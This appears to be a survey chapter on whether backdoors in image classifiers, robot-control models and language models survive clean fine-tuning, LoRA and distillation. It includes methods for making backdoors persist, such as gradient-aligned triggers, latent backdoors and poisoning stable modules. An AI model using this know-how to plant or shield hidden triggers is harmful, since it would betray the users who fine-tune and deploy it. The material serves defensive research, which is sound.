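*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* comes closest to the test missing from the BadNets paper. The researchers trained a backdoored network on 19,829 images of German traffic signs, then fine-tuned it on 3,158 images of Belgian signs, apparently without freezing any layers. They used ten matching classes from each country, which should have helped the old network's features carry over. Like Gu and colleagues, they measured untargeted damage. They used only backdoored networks that classified at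 least 75% of clean German signs correctly and were at most half as accurate when the trigger, a small checkerboard, was present.

During fine-tuning on clean Belgian signs, the BadNets backdoor faded slowly and accuracy on images with the checkerboard gradually recovered, while a backdoor that the researchers had made by directly editing the weights disappeared after one pass through the training data. The networks and triggers differed from those in the Swedish experiment, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the Swedish result depended heavily on the victim freezing the convolutional layers.

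## Why does training on clean data sometimes erase a backdoor and sometimes leave it?

Clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them never directly penalises the network's response to it. The backdoor can still fade, because some of the weights that produce that response also process ordinary inputs and change as the network learns from those inputs. How much it fades depends on which weights the backdoor shares with ordinary processing and how far training moves them. The effect is simple to calculate in the extreme case where they share no weights.

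### A backdoor that clean data cannot reach

Suppose a classifier tells stop signs from speed limit signs with a single score:

s = w·x + v·t

Here x is the list of the image's ordinary features and w holds their weights. The number t is 1 if the sticker is present and 0 if it is not, and v is its weight. A positive score means "speed limit" and a negative one means "stop". One stop sign scores −5 without the sticker. The attacker has trained v to be 8, so adding the sticker raises the score to 3, and the classifier labels it a speed limit sign.

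The victim then fine-tunes the classifier on clean photographs. Let p be the probability of "speed limit" that the classifier computes from s, and let y be 1 for a real speed limit sign and 0 for a stop sign. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to v is (p − y)·t. Every clean photograph has t = 0, so this gradient is zero even when the prediction is wrong, and gradient descent does not change v.

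Only weight decay shrinks v. This common addition to training pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With a learning rate, or step size, of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.01, each step multiplies v by 1 − 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.99999. After 10,000 steps, v has fallen from 8 to 8 × 0.99999^10,000, or about 7.2. The stop sign with the sticker now scores −5 + 7.2 = 2.2, so the model still classifies it as "speed limit". If the clean score stayed at −5, the victim would need about 47,000 steps to bring v below 5 and disable the backdoor.

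The backdoor can also fail even if v does not weaken. If fine-tuning makes the classifier more confident about stop signs and lowers the clean score from −5 to −9, adding 8 no longer makes the score positive.

Language models contain something close to v. A model looks up a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in its input. If a rare trigger word never occurs in the clean data, fine-tuning may not change its embedding at all. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) makes this point, but adds that fine-tuning still changes the model's inner connections, which can erase the backdoor. The toy model doesn't apply to those connections, because the language model uses them for every word.

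### Weights that do two jobs

In a deep network, a weight's gradient is its input activation multiplied by an error signal, which measures how much the loss would change if the unit receiving that activation changed slightly. If either the activation or the error signal is close to zero, the weight hardly changes.

The toy model's backdoor survives because the activation is zero on clean inputs. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) gives the same reason for doubting fine-tuning as a defence, since clean inputs can hardly affect the weights of dormant neurons. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) argues instead that a well-trained network already has a small loss on its original task, so more training on that task changes few weights by much, whether or not they belong to the backdoor.

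Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) looked for these effects in a real network in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs by blending a faint picture into each, then fine-tuned the network for 100 passes through a clean 5% of the training images. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. In the last convolutional layer, the size of most neurons' weights barely changed, and the gradients were tiny. The gradients were about as small for neurons unrelated to the backdoor as for those most involved in it, which fits the small-loss explanation better than the dormant-neuron one. However, they came from a single batch at the start of fine-tuning, so they may not represent the whole run.

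Fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data reduced a BadNets backdoor's success rate from 93.8% to 1.7%. Across ten attacks, the average success rate fell from 95.7% to 38.8%, with individual results between 1% and 94%. A network's small loss on clean images therefore can't by itself determine whether a backdoor survives. The direction in which the weights move also matters.

Let g_c be the gradient of the clean loss and g_b the gradient of the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger works. A clean training step moves the weights by −η·g_c, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, this changes the backdoor's loss by about −η(g_b · g_c). If the gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, so the step raises the backdoor's loss and weakens the backdoor. If the product is zero, as in the toy model, the step leaves the backdoor's loss almost unchanged. If it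 is positive, clean training also strengthens the backdoor, so sharing weights with ordinary inputs can protect it.

*BadCLIP++* (2026), which presents an attack on models that learn from paired images and text, proves that a training step on clean data does not reduce the attack success rate if the learning rate is small enough and the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses are aligned. The proof covers only a single step, and the gradients can stop being aligned over thousands of steps.

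### Why fewer poisoned images can make a backdoor harder to remove

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that backdoors learned from fewer examples lasted longer. They planted four kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks, poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of the images, and then retrained either the whole network or only its last layer on clean data.

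With at least 10% of the images poisoned, fine-tuning the whole network and retraining only the last layer both worked against the BadNets patch. Retraining the last layer brought the success rate of all four attacks below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. At 5% poisoning or less, both methods failed against the patch. With 1% poisoned, fine-tuning the whole network lowered the patch's success rate only from 100% to 99.83%.

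To find out why, the group plotted the activations entering the last layer in two dimensions for the blended-picture attack. At 10% poisoning, the images with the trigger formed their own cluster, but at 1% they were mixed in with the clean images of the target class. Retraining the last layer could not separate the two at that rate, because any last layer that classified the clean images correctly would give the triggered ones the same label.

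This seems to contradict the toy model, where the backdoor survives because the trigger has its own feature. A likely explanation is that triggered images in a separate cluster on the map can still activate many of the same neurons as clean images, in different proportions. Clean training then changes the weights on those neurons and does not have to preserve the trigger's effect. When triggered images share almost all of the target class's features, clean training has to preserve those features. If this is right, a backdoor is most likely to survive when it shares either almost nothing with ordinary inputs or almost everything with the target class, and least likely to survive in between. Min and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

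They did test whether moving the features would remove the backdoor. In one variant, they replaced the last layer with random weights and trained the whole network. In another, they froze the random last layer and trained everything before it, which forced the earlier layers to find new features that fitted it. Their final method, feature shift tuning, also starts from a random last layer but trains the whole network to minimise

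clean loss + α⟨w, w_old⟩

Here w holds the new last layer's weights, w_old holds the backdoored ones, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product ⟨w, w_old⟩ is large when w and w_old point in the same direction, so the penalty pushes them apart and the earlier layers have to adjust. The method also keeps w the same length as w_old, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without limit by making w longer.

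The table gives the results for the BadNets patch, in per cent.

| Training on clean data | Success rate, 1% poisoned | Success rate, 0.5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 94.5 |
| Last layer only | 100 | 100 | 94.0 |
| Whole network | 99.8 | 99.1 | 92.1 |
| Whole network, new last layer | 16.7 | 79.3 | 93.4 |
| All but a new, frozen last layer | 3.2 | 7.4 | 91.6 |
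| Feature shift tuning | 0.01 | 0.02 | 92.8 |

Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, feature shift tuning reduced the average attack success rate to 0.52%. It needed only ten passes through the clean data and worked with as few as 50 clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point on average, but on German traffic signs with 5% BadNets poisoning it fell from 98.9% to 94.1%.

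The 10% threshold does not hold in every experiment. Min and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning works against the blended picture at 10% poisoning, the rate at which 82% of Zhu and colleagues' attacks still succeeded. The two groups used slightly different networks and amounts of clean data, and neither group explains the discrepancy.

### Which layers change, and by how much

Freezing a layer preserves any part of the backdoor it contains. Yao and colleagues showed this with a backdoor designed for transfer learning. In a 16-layer face-recognition network, they trained the trigger to produce the target person's features at layer 14. If the victim retrained any layer before the 14th, the attack success rate fell to zero. The victim cannot know which layer the attacker chose, so retraining all of them is safest. With the small dataset typical of transfer learning, however, accuracy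 fell as the victim retrained more layers.

Freezing a layer does not preserve the link between the trigger and the answer if that link is in a later layer, as in the Swedish-sign experiment. Min and colleagues found something similar at high poisoning rates, where retraining only the last layer broke the link.

People who adapt large language models often freeze all the original weights. One popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds a learned matrix sBA to each large frozen weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices and s is a scaling factor. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, B and A together might contain 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

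Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) found in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that LoRA and similar methods leave backdoors almost intact. In one test on the language model LLaMA, the trigger was a fixed sentence. Full fine-tuning on clean film reviews reduced the attack's success rate to 14%, but the rate stayed near 100% with LoRA and three other parameter-efficient methods.

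Luong and Chen (2026) compared the methods on three tasks in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*. The attacker poisoned each model using one dataset, and the victim later fine-tuned it on another. The trigger was the meaningless word "mn". The table gives the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning, in per cent.

| Model | Film reviews, full | Film reviews, LoRA | Product reviews, full | Product reviews, LoRA | Grammar, full | Grammar, LoRA |
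|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.6 | 99.7 | 43.2 | 92.6 | 99.6 | 100 |
| RoBERTa | 13.8 | 99.7 | 46.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
| LLaMA | 33.7 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA never brought the attack's success rate below 92%. Full fine-tuning often did, but unpredictably. On film reviews, it lowered the rate to 14% in RoBERTa and 78% in BERT. In LLaMA, it removed much of the backdoor on film reviews but almost none on product reviews.

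The usual explanation for LoRA's weakness is that it trains too few numbers. Luong and Chen argue that the real problem is the small size of its changes and their direction. In terms of the toy model, LoRA does not strengthen the clean score enough to outweigh v. For a simplified linear classifier, they prove that the backdoor fails once

s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

The two σ terms measure the strength of the original weights and of the addition by the most each matrix can stretch an input. ρ_bd measures how strongly the trigger pushes towards the attacker's label. ρ_eff is how strongly the addition supports the correct label minus how strongly it responds to the trigger. The result holds only if ρ_eff is positive.

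In the networks Luong and Chen examined, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre, partly because the models had little left to learn. A BERT model poisoned on one set of reviews already classified 86% of the product reviews correctly before any fine-tuning. To test the theory, Luong and Chen multiplied the finished LoRA update in LLaMA by increasingly large factors. The attack success rate stayed near its maximum for small and moderate factors, then dropped sharply. By the time the factor reached 128, clean accuracy had fallen too, so enlarging the update is a poor way to remove the backdoor.

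### Learning rate and number of steps

A higher learning rate also moves the weights further. In the toy model, raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 makes weight decay ten times as strong, so after 10,000 steps v is only 2.9 and the backdoor no longer works. In a real network, the same change also disturbs the weights that the honest task depends on. Min and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network at rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The higher rates worked slightly better against the blended-picture trigger, but they reduced clean accuracy too much to be useful.

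Whether fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor seems to depend more on how far the weights move from their starting values than on the number of steps. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked networks with four different backdoors during fine-tuning on all the available clean data, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure to remove the backdoor. The networks tended to stay in a "backdoor region", where the loss on triggered images remains low. Moving the weights further from their starting values helped remove the backdoor while preserving performance on clean images.

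More training steps can still help remove a backdoor if each one continues to weaken it. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, for example, the BadNets backdoor faded gradually during training on Belgian signs. But 100 passes through the clean data left most of Zhu and colleagues' blended backdoor in place, while three passes almost eliminated a BadNets-style backdoor in one of the language models described below.

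### The new task and the attacker's answer

A new task usually gives the network more errors to correct, so training on it should move the weights further than more training on the old task would. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this by comparing an attacker who had the victim's own dataset with one who had only a similar dataset. After LoRA fine-tuning of LLaMA, the attack's average success rate was 99.5% with the victim's dataset and 90.3% with the similar one.

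The grammar results in Luong and Chen's table suggest the opposite. The attacker had poisoned the models on film reviews, and the victim then trained them to judge whether sentences were grammatically acceptable. This was the experiment's largest change of task, yet even full fine-tuning left attack success rates above 99%. The test may exaggerate the backdoor's survival, because the attacker's target label was also the dataset's label for unacceptable sentences, and adding the trigger "mn" makes a sentence less acceptable. The paper doesn't report an unpoisoned model's result for comparison. However, its repair method reduced the rate to about 5% in BERT and RoBERTa, so the trigger's effect on grammar probably doesn't explain rates near 100% by itself.

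A targeted backdoor also survives only if the model can still produce the attacker's chosen output. An image classifier loses its old labels when the victim replaces the last layer, but a chatbot has no task-specific layer to replace when its task changes. It can still produce the attacker's sentence after learning to write code or solve math problems, so in principle a targeted backdoor can survive a complete change of subject.

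### Repeated fine-tuning of language models

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, from December 2025, tests this with two successive rounds of clean training. The researchers used three small models: two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, and LLaMA3.2 with 1 billion. They planted backdoors in SST-2, a task where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. In the poisoned examples, the trigger made the model answer "sorry, I cannot answer that".

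The first round, called cleanup, trained the models on clean SST-2 examples. The second, cross-task round used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. For the two larger models, it also included 2,000 clean film reviews to stop the models from forgetting how to classify such reviews. Each round made three passes through its data.

The study compares four attacks. "BadNet" uses a fixed string of rare tokens, the word fragments a model reads. "BadNet-CE" chooses the tokens that most readily produce the attacker's answer. BadEdit changes the model's weights directly, without poisoned training data. P-Trojan, the researchers' own attack, chooses tokens that make the backdoor's gradient point in nearly the same direction as the clean task's, then trains the model on poisoned examples as usual.

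The table gives the attack success rate in per cent at the start, after cleanup and after cross-task training.

| Model | Attack | Start | After cleanup | After cross-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BadNet | 100 | 70 | below 30 |
| | BadNet-CE | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| | BadEdit | 69 | 48 | 51 |
| | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| | BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 17 |
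| | BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | BadNet | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| | BadNet-CE | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| | BadEdit | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The plain BadNets-style backdoor nearly disappeared in both larger models, mostly during cleanup, before the change of task. Its success rate fell to 0% and 4% while the models were still labelling film reviews, though in Qwen2.5-1.5B it had worked less than half the time even before cleanup. The backdoor largely survived cleanup only in the smallest model, where it then faded during cross-task training.

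Cleanup may have worked better here than in many of the image experiments because the attacker's output, "Sorry, I cannot answer that", is never the right label for a film review. Every clean example therefore trains the model to say something else. With an image classifier, the attacker's target class is the right answer for some clean images, so clean training keeps training the model to produce it.

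The study also reports a score called Persis, which is the attack success rate after fine-tuning divided by the rate before it. BadNet in LLaMA3.2-1B scores 2/87, or 2.3%. BadEdit in Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 52/53, or 98%, even though the attack fails almost half the time. A high Persis score therefore means that fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoor, but does not measure how well the backdoor worked beforehand.

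BadEdit's scores need particular caution because the paper reports following BadEdit's original setup but does not specify which answer counted as a success. If it was one of the two film-review labels, a model without the backdoor would also give that answer about half the time, and the scores would be very weak evidence that the backdoor survived. The paper gives no baseline from such a model that could rule this out.

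P-Trojan's results are much clearer. In one comparison on film reviews, the researchers measured how closely the clean and backdoor gradients aligned, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. BadNet scored 0.20 and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% during cleanup, while P-Trojan scored 0.60 and stayed at 100%. A score of 0.20 is slightly positive, so for small steps clean training should have helped BadNet's backdoor too, although the paper describes its gradients as conflicting. The paper's bound also contains a term that grows with the square of the total change in the weights, and BadNet's alignment may have been too weak to offset it.

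The backdoor also survived when the researchers reversed the two rounds, when they planted it in the mathematics task instead, and when they fine-tuned the model on film reviews with five ratings instead of two, with a success rate of at least 98% each time. But it made the model worse at mathematics. After both rounds, the P-Trojan version of Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor, a gap that a careful user might notice.

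The final comparison, again with P-Trojan in Qwen2.5-1.5B, shows the effect of users' attempts to preserve a model's earlier abilities. All figures are percentages.

| Cross-task training | Attack success rate | Film reviews | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 67 | 80.8 | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| All weights, with clean film reviews | 100 | 87.8 | 41.0 | 46.2 |
| Some weights frozen | 100 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 9.8 |

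Without the extra film reviews, the model lost some of its skill at classifying them and about a third of the backdoor's effectiveness. Adding the reviews restored part of the skill and all of the backdoor's effectiveness, as one would expect if both depended on the same weights. Freezing some of the weights also preserved both, but the model then solved fewer than one in ten programming tasks.

In this study, 40% of the 5,000 training examples were poisoned. In Min and colleagues' image networks, ordinary fine-tuning removed the BadNets backdoor only when at least 10% of the images were poisoned. A plain BadNets-style backdoor might therefore have lasted longer in these language models if far fewer examples had been poisoned, but the study did not vary the poisoning rate.

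## Can a backdoor be built to survive fine-tuning?

A backdoor can be built to survive fine-tuning. P-Trojan, which kept working through two rounds of clean training, is one of several attacks designed for a victim who will train the model further. These attacks depend on different things staying unchanged, such as the early layers, the meaning of the labels, or the modules that fine-tuning barely alters. Most work almost every time when that condition holds, but some fail completely when it doesn't.

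### Tying the trigger to features

When the victim in the BadNets experiment retrained the American network on Swedish signs, they threw away the layers that linked the sticker to the attacker's answer. Yao and colleagues designed the latent backdoor to keep working after those layers are removed. It links the trigger to the activations that a certain class produces inside the network. That class has to appear in the victim's later model, but it doesn't need to be among the published network's answers.

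Suppose an attacker publishes a classifier of German traffic signs and expects someone to adapt it to American ones. The attacker collects pictures of American stop signs and temporarily trains the network to recognise them. Next, they search for a trigger pattern that makes other images produce activations like a stop sign's at some layer K. They then adjust the weights to minimise

classification loss + λ · D(F_K(x with trigger), φ)

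Here F_K gives the activations at layer K, φ is the typical activation pattern of a stop sign, D measures the difference between the two, and λ weights the second term. Finally, the attacker restores the original last layer, so the published network has no output for American stop signs that anyone could test.

The victim completes the backdoor by adding American stop signs as a class and training the later layers to output that class whenever layer K produces activations close to φ. An image with the trigger produces nearly the same activations, so the model assigns it to the same class, however the victim trains the later layers. This argument holds only if the victim freezes every layer up to K.

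In the traffic sign test, the victim froze six convolutional layers and trained the last two on 17 kinds of American sign. The trigger, a square covering 4% of the image, produced the attacker's chosen answer 100% of the time. Accuracy on images without the trigger was 85.6%, compared with 84.7% for a network adapted from one without a backdoor. The attacker used 50 images from the victim's data source, but 16 smartphone photographs of stop signs also gave a 100% success rate. With a single photograph, the average success rate was 67%.

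The attack has drawbacks that the traffic-sign result doesn't show. On faces it also succeeded every time, but clean accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% for the network without a backdoor. Unlike a BadNets attacker, the attacker can't freely choose the trigger's pattern. Randomly generated patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time in the traffic-sign test.

The attack's main weakness is that it relies on the victim freezing every layer before the one chosen for the backdoor. In Yao and colleagues' face-recognition test, retraining any of those layers reduced the success rate to zero. An attacker who publishes the pretrained model can encourage the victim to freeze them by recommending which layers to retrain, as publishers often do. Choosing an earlier layer would make the backdoor more likely to survive, but Yao and colleagues could not move it much earlier than the last convolutional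 layer or the first fully connected one.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this weakness on a deeper network, ResNet-50, with a victim who trained every layer. The latent backdoor switched the network's answer to the attacker's target for only 1.9% of medical tissue images and 0.14% of aerial photographs. These figures exclude images that belonged to the target class or that the network already assigned to it without the trigger. Counting every triggered image that the network assigned to the target class gives 57% for the same attack on tissue images. But there were only two classes, "tumor" and "no tumor", so the trigger didn't cause most of that 57%.

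### Planning for the victim's training

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, considered a victim who downloads a language model and trains all its weights. They wrote the attacker's problem as two optimisations, one inside the other:

θ_P = argmin L_P(FT(θ)), where FT(θ) = argmin L_FT(θ)

θ stands for the weights the attacker publishes, and FT(θ) for the weights after the victim has fine-tuned them. L_FT is the victim's loss on clean data. L_P is the backdoor's loss, which is low when inputs with the trigger get the attacker's answer. The attacker needs L_P to be low after the victim's training, whatever its value before.

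Solving this directly is impractical, because the attacker would have to simulate a whole fine-tuning run to evaluate each candidate set of weights. Kurita and colleagues therefore considered only the victim's first fine-tuning step. That step, like any clean training step, weakens the backdoor if the gradients ∇L_P and ∇L_FT point in opposing directions.

A film review shows why they might. The victim wants "a lifeless movie" to count as negative, while the attacker wants "a cf lifeless movie" to count as positive. Any change that makes "lifeless" weigh more heavily in the model's answer helps the victim and hurts the attacker. To reduce the conflict, Kurita and colleagues trained the model on

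L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The second term is zero when the gradients don't conflict and grows as the conflict increases. An attacker without the victim's data can estimate L_FT from a similar dataset. P-Trojan later used the same idea to choose the trigger as well.

Their triggers were rare words such as "cf", whose embeddings fine-tuning hardly alters. Before the poisoned training, they also replaced each trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words strongly associated with the target answer, such as "great" and "amazing" for a positive review. The model therefore began that training already treating "cf" much like a word of praise.

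They tested the attack on BERT, an early language model. The table shows the percentage of negative film reviews that the fine-tuned model classified as positive after a trigger was added. "Harsher" training used a learning rate 2.5 times as high and batches a quarter of the size.

| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning, standard training | Full method, standard training | Plain poisoning, harsher training | Full method, harsher training |
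|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own reviews | 100 | 100 | 39.5 | 63.1 |
| IMDb film reviews | 14.5 | 100 | 10.3 | 52.8 |
| Yelp business reviews | 100 | 100 | 25.5 | 50.0 |
| Amazon product reviews | 100 | 100 | 14.7 | 55.8 |

A model without a backdoor made the same mistake on 4.2% of reviews after standard training and 6.3% after harsher training. Under standard training, plain BadNets-style poisoning did as well as the full method in three of four cases, so those results are little evidence of the value of designing a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. The two methods differed more clearly under harsher training, although even the full method then lost between a third and a half of its effect. The harsher training also lowered the victim's clean accuracy by about two points.

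The gradient penalty's contribution is less clear. Under harsher training, the penalty without the new embeddings did worse than plain poisoning when the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews. With Amazon reviews, plain poisoning plus the new embeddings reached 57%, about the same as the full method. The full method did best with the other three datasets.

Spam filters were harder to backdoor than toxic-comment detectors. Under standard training, an attacker with comments from another source could make the fine-tuned model label 97% to 100% of toxic comments harmless. With the victim's own emails, the full method got 58% of spam through and left the filter almost as good as one without a backdoor. Plain poisoning got 97% through but ruined the filter on ordinary email. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam emails contain so many signs of spam that a few odd words can't easily outweigh them.

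### Using weights that fine-tuning barely moves

An attacker can also avoid much of the conflict by keeping the backdoor out of the weights that the victim will change most. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Inject Once Survive Later* on models that control robots. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements, and users normally fine-tune them on demonstrations of their own tasks.

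The group first fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and measured how much each module's weights and activations changed. The modules that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the ones that produce movements and process the robot's own position. The group then trained only the stable modules on poisoned demonstrations, in which an object such as a blue mug led to the wrong movements. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on clean demonstrations, as a user would.

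The table compares their attack with BadVLA, an earlier attack on the same kind of model, after this clean fine-tuning. The last three columns give the average share of tasks the robot completed with the trigger in view. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Success, new attack | Success, BadVLA | Tasks completed, honest model | Tasks completed, new attack | Tasks completed, BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
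| OpenVLA model, simulation | 95.3 | 31.7 | 95.4 | 3.1 | 62.2 |
| SpatialVLA model, simulation | 91.7 | 39.4 | 42.6 | 0.7 | 21.9 |
| Real robot arm | 79.8 | 36.6 | 29.0 | 5.3 | 19.0 |

"Success" has an unusual meaning here. Zhou and colleagues calculate it as

(1 − T_attacked / T_honest) × (C_attacked / C_honest)

T is the share of tasks completed with the trigger, and C is the share completed without it. An attack therefore scores well if the robot fails when the mug is present and works normally when it is absent. The robot doesn't have to make the movement the attacker chose, so success here is closer to the untargeted damage in the Swedish-sign experiment than to Yao and colleagues' targeted result.

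The backdoor's effect on the real robot was also smaller than the score suggests. The clean model completed only 29% of its tasks with the mug in view, so the backdoor raised the failure rate from 71% to 95%. The OpenVLA result is much stronger evidence because the clean model nearly always succeeded in that test.

Results from placing the backdoor in different parts of the model support the group's explanation. On the OpenVLA tasks, poisoning only the stable modules gave 95.3%, poisoning the whole model gave 42.2%, and poisoning only the modules that change most gave 10.8%. An ordinary BadNets-style attack scored 7.8%. BadVLA is a less informative comparison because its designers assumed an attacker who could influence the user's fine-tuning.

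Zhou and colleagues measured stability on the same families of tasks that they later used to test the OpenVLA attack, so the attacker had good information about the user's tasks. The SpatialVLA result is some evidence that the attack can work when the attacker's data matches the user's less closely, because in that test their demonstrations came from different collections. A user who deliberately trained the image and language modules harder would remove the condition the attack depends on.

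### Passing a backdoor to a new network

Some developers distill a downloaded network instead of fine-tuning it. They use it as the teacher for a new, often smaller network, the student. They show both networks the same images and train the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The student receives none of the teacher's weights, so a backdoor can reach it only through those probabilities.

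An ordinary backdoor usually doesn't pass from a teacher model to a student, because the developer's images don't contain the trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. A BadNets patch worked 99.1% of the time in the teacher and 0.11% in the student, about the rate expected from random guessing. Three other well-known triggers each worked less than 1% of the time in the student.

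Lee and colleagues then reversed the usual order of the attack by searching for a pattern that many ordinary photographs already share and changing only the labels of the photographs that have it. Depending on the version of the attack, the pattern is either a small patch in the bottom right corner or the coarse distribution of light and dark across the whole image. The teacher learns to give these photographs the attacker's label, and trains the student to do the same whenever the student's clean training data contain similar photographs. To use the backdoor, the attacker copies the pattern into an image of their choice.

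In the student, the corner patch succeeded 96.2% of the time and the coarse pattern 96.7%. With a smaller teacher and student, the figures were 94.8% and 99.0%. The backdoor also passed between networks of quite different designs, with success rates between 85% and 96%.

Unlike ordinary backdoors, this one makes the teacher misclassify some clean photographs, because its trigger occurs in them. The teacher's clean accuracy fell from 76.7% to 73.1% with the corner patch and to 74.6% with the coarse pattern. The attacker had relabelled 5% of the training images for the corner patch and 3% for the coarse pattern, in a dataset where an average class contains 0.1%. The student can learn the rule only if the teacher follows it on ordinary photographs, but a teacher that does so will choose the target class far too often. A user who counted the teacher's predictions by class could probably notice.

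Lee and colleagues also varied the images used for distillation. The backdoor survived when the student learned from a different collection of photographs, and even when it learned from computer-generated images, although the student trained on generated images was only about 15% accurate. With photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, including the target class, the two versions succeeded 94.7% and 99.96% of the time. Both success rates fell to zero when the researchers removed the target class.

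They attribute the zero success rate to the student no longer seeing relevant examples. That explanation seems incomplete, because the attacker chose a pattern that is common in clean photographs, so images of other classes should still contain it. The student's set of output classes may matter more. If it included only the classes in the student's training data, the student could not output the attacker's target class, and the success rate would have to be zero. Under either explanation, a targeted backdoor can work only if the victim keeps the target class.

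Whether a backdoor survives distillation also doesn't reliably predict whether it survives fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 1% of the data, the coarse pattern still worked 99.8% of the time in a ResNet-50 network but only 3% of the time in the smaller ResNet-18. A blended-picture trigger had the opposite weakness in ResNet-50. It worked 99.9% of the time after fine-tuning but only 0.1% of the time in the distilled student.

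### A network that gradient descent cannot change

The attacks described so far try to limit the damage that clean training does to a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can in principle prevent this damage altogether. They showed that for any neural network, there is another that computes exactly the same function and that gradient descent never changes, whatever loss the victim uses. This second network is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

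The formal condition for a backdoor to persist through fine-tuning is ∇ℓ(w) = 0, where w is the network's weights and ℓ is the victim's loss. If every gradient is zero, no number of gradient steps will change the weights.

The construction uses three identical copies of the original network and a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in one copy can change only that copy's answer, so the majority stays the same and the output's derivative with respect to that weight is zero. The final unit compares the number of votes with 3/2. Because the copies always agree, that number is either 0 or 3, so small changes to the unit's weights or threshold can't change the output either. Since every derivative of the output is zero, the gradient of any loss computed from it is also zero by the chain rule.

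The theorem is much less alarming in practice than it sounds. The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1. A small change to a weight usually has no effect in such a network even without the copies, which is one reason people train networks with smoother units such as ReLU. The protection also covers the whole network, including the parts the victim wants to improve, so a victim who tried to teach it a new task would see that the loss never fell. The proof doesn't cover weight decay or a victim who replaces the voting unit with a new layer.

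A less general argument in the same paper is closer to a usable attack. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor that activates only when the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that nobody can produce without a secret key. One part of the network checks the signature while the rest does the normal task. On ordinary inputs, the checker's output is negative and a ReLU sets it to zero. No gradient then reaches the checker's weights, just as none reached the trigger's weight v in the sign classifier with a single score, but the rest of the network can still learn. They offer this as an intuition and do not test it on a fine-tuned model. They also leave open how far their other backdoors, which nobody can efficiently detect even from the weights, could persist.

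*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that label poisoning cannot install such a checker. If labelled examples are enough to teach a network which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. The threat therefore comes from a malicious publisher, who can write the weights directly.

### How much the attacker has to know

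None of the experiments above shows a backdoor that survives everything a victim might do. Yao and colleagues' attacker needs to know which layers the victim will freeze and which class they will add. Kurita and colleagues' attacker doesn't need the victim's data but has to know the task, since every substitute dataset had the same labels as the victim's. Jin and colleagues say that their attack, which stays dormant until fine-tuning, needs images from the victim's kind of task, including the target class. They do not claim that it works on unrelated tasks. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* describes the victim's training as something the attacker can't predict, but the first round of that training used a clean version of the dataset the attacker had poisoned.

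This knowledge is often easy to get because many people fine-tune on public datasets. Kurita and colleagues point out that an attacker can also attract victims with the expected task by advertising a model as specialised for a particular field. An attacker who is unsure of the target can plant several backdoors. In Yao and colleagues' face-recognition test, the success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three target people and was 60% with nine.

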